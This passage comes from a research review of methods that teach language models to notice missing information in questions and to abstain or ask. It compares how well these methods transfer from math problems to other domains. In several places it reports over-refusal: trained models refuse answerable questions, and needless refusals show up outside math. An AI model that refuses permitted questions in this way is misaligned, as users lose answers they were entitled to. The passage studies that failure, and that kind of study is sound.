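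*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that the value of a question is the improvement its answer makes possible. For a missing number, the comparison can be written as a simple rule. Let s be the probability that the assumed value is right, w the average cost of a wrong one and q the cost of asking. Stating the assumption is better when

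(1 − s)w < q

If a wrong assumption is five times as bad as a question, the model should state its assumption instead of asking when that assumption is more than 80% likely to be right. The assumption that the definition covers 11 probably meets that threshold, but the assumption that a pizza has 12 slices doesn't. How bad a wrong assumption is (w) also depends on whether the user notices it, so the model should state the assumption next to the answer, not only in the trace.

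When the result is a short formula, a model can give a conditional answer instead of guessing the missing value. For the pizza problem, it could answer 5N/12 − 2, where N is the number of slices, and add that 12 slices would leave 3 and 24 would leave 8. This is less useful if the user can't read algebra, or if the missing premise is a rule or relation that a single variable can't replace.

Stating an assumption doesn't guarantee a good answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines AI agents that research a question and write a report. When the agents noticed that a request was incomplete, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, these reports lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the gap. However, agents may be more likely to notice a gap when a request leaves out more, and the missing information would itself lower the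 quality of their reports.

Asking questions takes the user's time, and it can also make the user check the answer less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

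The questions also made the recommendations more personal, so Zheng and colleagues can't attribute the effect to the questions alone. The tasks weren't math problems. If the effect carries over to math, a user who has just told the model how many slices the pizza had may be less likely to catch a subtraction mistake.

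## Tests outside mathematics

A model that has learned to notice a missing number may still overlook a gap in a medical question or a request to book a meeting. Researchers developed most of these methods on math problems and tested them mainly on more math. Three types of test would support broader use, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- New problems of the same kind: the model handles shortened math problems it hasn't seen before. It may have learned something that only works in math.
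- The same deletion procedure in a new domain: researchers remove information from, say, history questions. Success shows that the skill isn't tied to arithmetic, but the gaps are still artificial.
- Naturally incomplete requests: a person left something out without meaning to. This is closest to ordinary use.

Many of the results so far come from new math problems of the same kind. Three of the models that Song and colleagues trained only on math also abstained on most unanswerable factual questions, but they may have learned to refuse factual questions in general.

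### GRIL on questions with premises removed

GRIL rewards a model for stopping when a premise is missing and then solving the problem once it has the premise. Qiu and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions outside math, using models trained only on math. They removed premises from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, to produce 1,055 and 1,170 incomplete questions respectively.

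GRIL improved detection and success on both sets. Qiu and colleagues plot these results but give only one number in the text, a gain of more than 18 percentage points in success on CommonsenseQA for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The same model gained about 60 points on shortened GSM8K problems, so the benefit was probably much smaller outside math.

The test also doesn't show whether the models could tell incomplete questions from complete ones. A model that flagged every question would score perfectly on detection, and its success rate would probably improve too, because flagging brings the missing text. False alarms were rare on math, but Qiu and colleagues don't report how often they occurred in the new domains. In those domains, they also compare GRIL only with untrained models, not with the prompt that produced much of the detection gain on math.

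Deleting a sentence that contains a number may also not suit commonsense questions, which are often a single sentence and depend on knowledge that the text leaves out on purpose. Qiu and colleagues say they used the same procedure but don't explain how they chose what to remove.

### Judge-Then-Solve on history, science and medicine

Judge-Then-Solve (JTS) makes a model decide whether a question is answerable before solving it. Gu and colleagues trained it mainly on math, then tested it on shortened math problems and on four sets from AbstentionBench: history and math questions from MMLU, graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and medical diagnosis questions from MedIQ. The incomplete MMLU and GPQA questions lack everything before the final question, so they mostly test how JTS handles deleted text in a new domain.

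The main results average all of these sets, weighted by number of questions. Gu and colleagues don't report abstention, accuracy or over-refusal for any single set, so the DeepSeek model's high overall abstention rate could combine a nearly perfect score on math with a much lower one on medicine. The missing breakdown matters because they use medicine to argue that more refusals are acceptable if they reduce fabricated answers.

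Entropy is reported separately for the AbstentionBench questions and the shortened math problems. On incomplete questions, JTS raised average entropy from 0.40 to 0.84 for the AbstentionBench sets and from 0.28 to 0.45 for the math sets. JTS therefore also changed responses outside its training sets, although entropy doesn't show how many of those responses were abstentions.

The same figures also contain a clue about response length. Gu and colleagues give an overall average that counts every token equally, so the share of tokens that came from AbstentionBench can be worked out from the three averages. Before training, it was

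(0.3594 − 0.2827) / (0.4038 − 0.2827) = 63%

After JTS training, the share was 44%. If the questions were the same, responses to AbstentionBench questions must have shrunk by about twice the factor that responses to the math sets did. This fits with more abstention outside the training sets, because JTS responses end early when the model abstains. However, the AbstentionBench group includes MMLU's math questions, and a short response can also be a wrong answer.

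### SURE by reason for abstaining

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models with SURE, which rewards a model for stopping soon after it mentions missing information. They used questions from AbstentionBench as well as grade-school math, then tested the models on other questions from the same collections. Their results outside math show whether the gains depend on the reason for abstaining, but not whether they transfer to a domain absent from training.

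The table separates subjective and false-premise questions from all other AbstentionBench questions. An example of a false-premise question is whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. The figures are percentages across the 4-billion-parameter models.

| Reward | Abstention, subjective or false premise | Abstention, other | Accuracy, subjective or false premise | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
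| Untrained | 46 | 69 | 64 | 72 |
| SURE | 61 | 77 | 66 | 72 |
| Accuracy only | 73 | 85 | 56 | 69 |
| Length penalty | 73 | 84 | 57 | 64 |

All three rewards increased abstention in both groups. SURE increased it least but was the only one that didn't lower accuracy on answerable questions. The group of subjective and false-premise questions makes up 17% of the 500 AbstentionBench test questions, or about 85. If half of them are answerable, an 8-point drop in accuracy amounts to only three or four questions per model.

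SURE's penalty applies only after a sentence that says information is missing. A model can point out that leopards have no wings without writing such a sentence, so the gain on these questions probably comes from the part of the reward given for correct responses. The "other" group includes questions with missing context, questions with no known answer, and questions whose answers may have changed. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't give separate results for the questions with missing context.

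They also tested the trained models on ordinary questions from HotpotQA, MMLU and ProofWriter, a set of logic problems. SURE harmed performance on these questions no more than the other rewards did. The tests show that the models kept their general abilities, but they don't measure whether the models abstain in new domains. Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend testing on more abstention datasets.

### Whether a probe trained on math works elsewhere

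Xiros and colleagues studied hidden states only on math and describe the extension to general question answering as an open question. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested answerability probes across domains. They used six instruction-tuned models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and two datasets for each of three reasons a question may be unanswerable:

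- The question leaves something out: SUM and UMWP, the two math sets.
- The accompanying passage leaves something out: SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, which ask questions about a text.
- Nobody knows the answer: SelfAware and KUQ, with questions such as whether people invented math or discovered it.

The probes read the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything, so they can't rely on expressions of doubt in a trace. The researchers trained each probe on one dataset and applied it unchanged to the others. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the six models, where 0.5 is chance.

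| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average per model) | 0.94–0.98 |
| One math set, tested on the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set, tested on the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Math and SQuAD 2.0, in either direction | 0.38–0.94 |
| Math and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware, tested on SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes worked reliably on a second dataset whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason as those in the first. When probes were transferred between math problems and questions about passages, the results ranged from excellent to worse than chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.17 rates an answerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than an actually unanswerable one 83% of the time.

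The results depend heavily on which layer the probe reads. The table's figures for math and passages come from the layer that did best on average across all six datasets. With the layer that did best across only four of them, the figures for math and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. A developer without labeled examples from the new domain would have to choose the layer using the training data alone. When Kamiński and colleagues did this, all six models met the researchers' preset criterion for poor transfer, an average AUROC of 0.65 or less on other datasets or a drop of at least 0.20.

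The study includes a control that the earlier probe studies on math don't report, a classifier based only on which words a question contains. It scored 0.24 on SUM, probably because each altered problem has a nearly identical answerable twin with the opposite label. The probes scored far higher on both math sets and both passage sets, so they must use more than individual words. But the control doesn't capture awkward phrasing, so the math probes could still be responding to signs of editing. This is less of a concern for MuSiQue, because the same question appears with both labels and only a supporting paragraph changes.

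On SelfAware and KUQ, the word classifier scored 0.94. In both sets, the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so a probe could learn the style of each source. After Kamiński and colleagues removed everything in the hidden states that the words could predict, probes trained on SelfAware scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on SUM in three of the six models. The researchers conclude that it is still unclear whether models represent "nobody knows" separately from "information is missing".

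To detect unanswerable questions, Lavi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions at many layers and positions. They then chose among these directions by their effect on abstention. The chosen directions transferred between passage datasets more consistently than an ordinary trained classifier. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions caught fell by an average of 7.4% with the directions and 30.2% with the classifier. The classifier transferred better on MuSiQue, however, by overall F1. The directions also worked to some extent on subjective questions.

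A probe that ranks questions well still needs a threshold, and thresholds transfer poorly. Lavi and colleagues found that the best threshold differed between datasets and that adjusting it for each one improved results. Kamiński and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they used a probe to decide when to abstain in a domain it hadn't been trained on. For Qwen3.5-9B and Granite-4.1-8B, the probe flagged none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions but 94% to 99% of the math problems, even though half of the math problems were answerable.

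A one-sentence instruction to abstain worked better than this probe in all four models tested. Across math problems, passages and SelfAware, the models responded correctly to 32% to 43% of the questions without help, 52% to 61% with the probe, and 58% to 66% with the instruction.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE with a method that uses a probe and an inserted warning, and found that retraining the probe on mixed questions doesn't guarantee an improvement.

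### Conversations and coding tasks

People often give the details of a request over several messages. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance fell by an average of 30% when the information was spread over several turns. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations to test whether a probe could detect when a model has enough information. In each, a simulated user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time. The tasks are solving grade-school math problems, writing small Python functions, and writing sentences that include a given set of facts. A fixed rule labels the conversation incomplete until the user has revealed everything the task needs.

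Probes trained on single questions failed on the conversations. In three of the four models tested, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 at the layers where they had worked best before. They classified the information as complete too early in 74% to 98% of the conversations, usually by one or two turns. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but a classifier given only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91.

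The researchers then used the retrained probes to decide when the model should ask a question. When a probe flagged a turn as incomplete, the software prompted the model to ask for the most important missing requirement. A language model playing the user picked the hidden requirement that answered the question and sent it word for word. A person who checked 60 of these exchanges judged 56 correct.

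The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result, pooled across the three kinds of task.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Recap of all user messages before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
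| Questions when the probe flags a gap | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Questions whenever information is really missing | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Questions at random times | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Questions until the user has nothing to add | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

Without intervention, the models answered too early in 92% to 99% of the conversations. The probe caught 68% to 90% of the incomplete turns, and 74% to 88% of the turns it flagged were incomplete. It did much better than asking at random. Compared with no intervention, however, it clearly helped only Granite and Gemma, and it made Qwen worse. The recap scored 14 points higher than the probe in Qwen and Granite.

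Better detection of incomplete turns would have added little. Even when questions came only at incomplete turns, success rose by at most 8 points over the probe. Conversations in which the model answered too early ended correctly about as often as the others, because the model revised its answer when the remaining requirements arrived. Kamiński and colleagues therefore attribute most of the remaining problem to how models use the reply to a question. Among the methods that rely on timed questions, asking until the user had nothing left to add worked best, but it requires knowing how many requirements the user has.

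The models were small and instruction-tuned, and a limit of 384 tokens cut off many of their replies. The simulated user also never misunderstood a question or gave wrong information. Kamiński and colleagues recommend against using the gates as a safeguard because they didn't beat simple prompts.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) examines longer coding tasks. An agent receives an incomplete software request, asks a simulated user its questions in one round, and then starts coding. Test suites check whether the code works. Across 700 incomplete tasks, the study uses Shapley values to estimate how much each type of information contributes to success. A Shapley value is the average change in the result when one item is added, across all possible combinations of the others.

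Asking more questions often brought no further improvement, and performance sometimes declined. Extra questions take up the user's time, and the replies can add irrelevant or unusable information to the context. The study uses rewards to train an agent to ask for information that affects the result and that a user can provide. Ask-Condition-Abstain RL does not check whether the requested information meets either condition.

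Of the methods developed on math, these studies tried only the answerability probe in conversations or coding tasks, and it had to be retrained to work. They didn't test GRIL, JTS, SURE or Ask-Condition-Abstain RL in either setting. Results from models trained on software tasks can't show whether a model that learned to ask for missing numbers in math would also ask a programmer useful questions.

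### Why ordinary requests differ from math problems

Suppose a user in Chicago writes, "Book a 45-minute call with Ana on Thursday at 3." Ana is in Lisbon, six hours ahead. The call would start at 9 p.m. for Ana if the user means Chicago time, or at 9 a.m. for the user if they mean Lisbon time. Under the definition used for math problems, the request has no single answer, so the model should abstain or ask.

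But the request leaves out much more than the time zone. It doesn't say which Thursday, whether 3 means the afternoon, or whether the call is by phone or video. In a math problem, one missing number can be the only obstacle to an answer. In an ordinary request, many details are missing, and a model that stopped for each of them would be useless. A good assistant has to decide how to handle each one:

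- Use a default. "Thursday" usually means the next one, and few people schedule calls for 3 a.m.
- Look it up. The calendar may show where Ana works and when earlier calls took place.
- Ask about a preference. The user may want video for this call, and no record may say so.

The earlier rule for stating an assumption, (1 − s)w < q, can also cover looking something up. Suppose asking a question has a penalty of 1 and booking a call at the wrong time has a penalty of 10. If the model is 70% sure that the user means Chicago time, assuming so has an average penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so asking is better. Now suppose that checking the calendar has a penalty of 0.1 and shows that earlier calls with Ana were all at 3 p.m. in Lisbon. If this makes Lisbon time 95% likely, checking and then assuming Lisbon time has an average penalty of 0.05 × 10 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is lower than the penalty for asking.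 The model should then book the call for 9 a.m. in Chicago and tell the user which time zone it assumed.

Training on math problems could discourage a model from looking up missing information. JTS would end the reasoning before the model could check a source such as a calendar, and GRIL would make it wait for the user. SURE would penalize the model for searching for the missing fact, even if it found it. These effects do little harm in a math problem with nothing to look up.

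Defaults also make it harder to label training data. When eight of the researchers checked an early version of Kamiński and colleagues' conversations, they found that the lists of necessary requirements often included ones that only confirmed a default, so a model could have completed the task correctly without them. The researchers shortened the lists and dropped 81 of the 504 conversations because of this and other problems. Labels can be unreliable even for questions about a passage. Lavi and colleagues found that 26% of the failures they examined had incorrect labels. In another 24%, the passage contained the answer but didn't connect it to the question.

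A preference may have no correct value. A real user, unlike GRIL's simulated one, may not have decided between phone and video. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that missing premises in open-ended tasks can be personal goals and trade-offs. A test for such premises would have to measure how useful a question is and how much effort the user needs to answer it.

The right amount of caution may also differ between subjects. Nearly all of Abstain-R1's needless refusals were outside math, so a developer who tested for them only on math problems would miss them.

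### The strongest transfer evidence for each method

For each method, the table lists the evidence that goes furthest beyond its training data. None of this evidence comes from non-math requests that users accidentally left incomplete.

| Method | Strongest test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to abstain | Passages and unanswerable factual questions, pooled with math | 58–66% correct responses, up from 32–43% | No separate result outside math |
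| Answerability probe | Transfer between math and passages | AUROC from 0.17 to 0.94 | Depends on the layer and fails on conversations |
| Direction chosen by its effect on abstention | New passage datasets | 7.4% average drop in unanswerable questions caught | Developed on passages, not math |
| Probe with inserted warning | Mixed questions, after retraining | Abstention unchanged at 79% | Doesn't test transfer, and 33% over-refusal |
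| Reward for "I don't know" | Unanswerable factual questions after math training | 70–99% abstention in three models | No answerable factual questions |
| GRIL | Premises removed in two new domains | Higher detection and success | No false-alarm rate in the new domains |
| Judge-Then-Solve | Missing context in history, science and medicine, pooled with math | 72–89% abstention | No results for single subjects |
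| SURE | New questions from its training collections | Abstention up 8 to 15 points on AbstentionBench | No new domain |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain RL | New math problems | Behavior Scores of 47 to 52 for Qwen3-8B | Only math problems |
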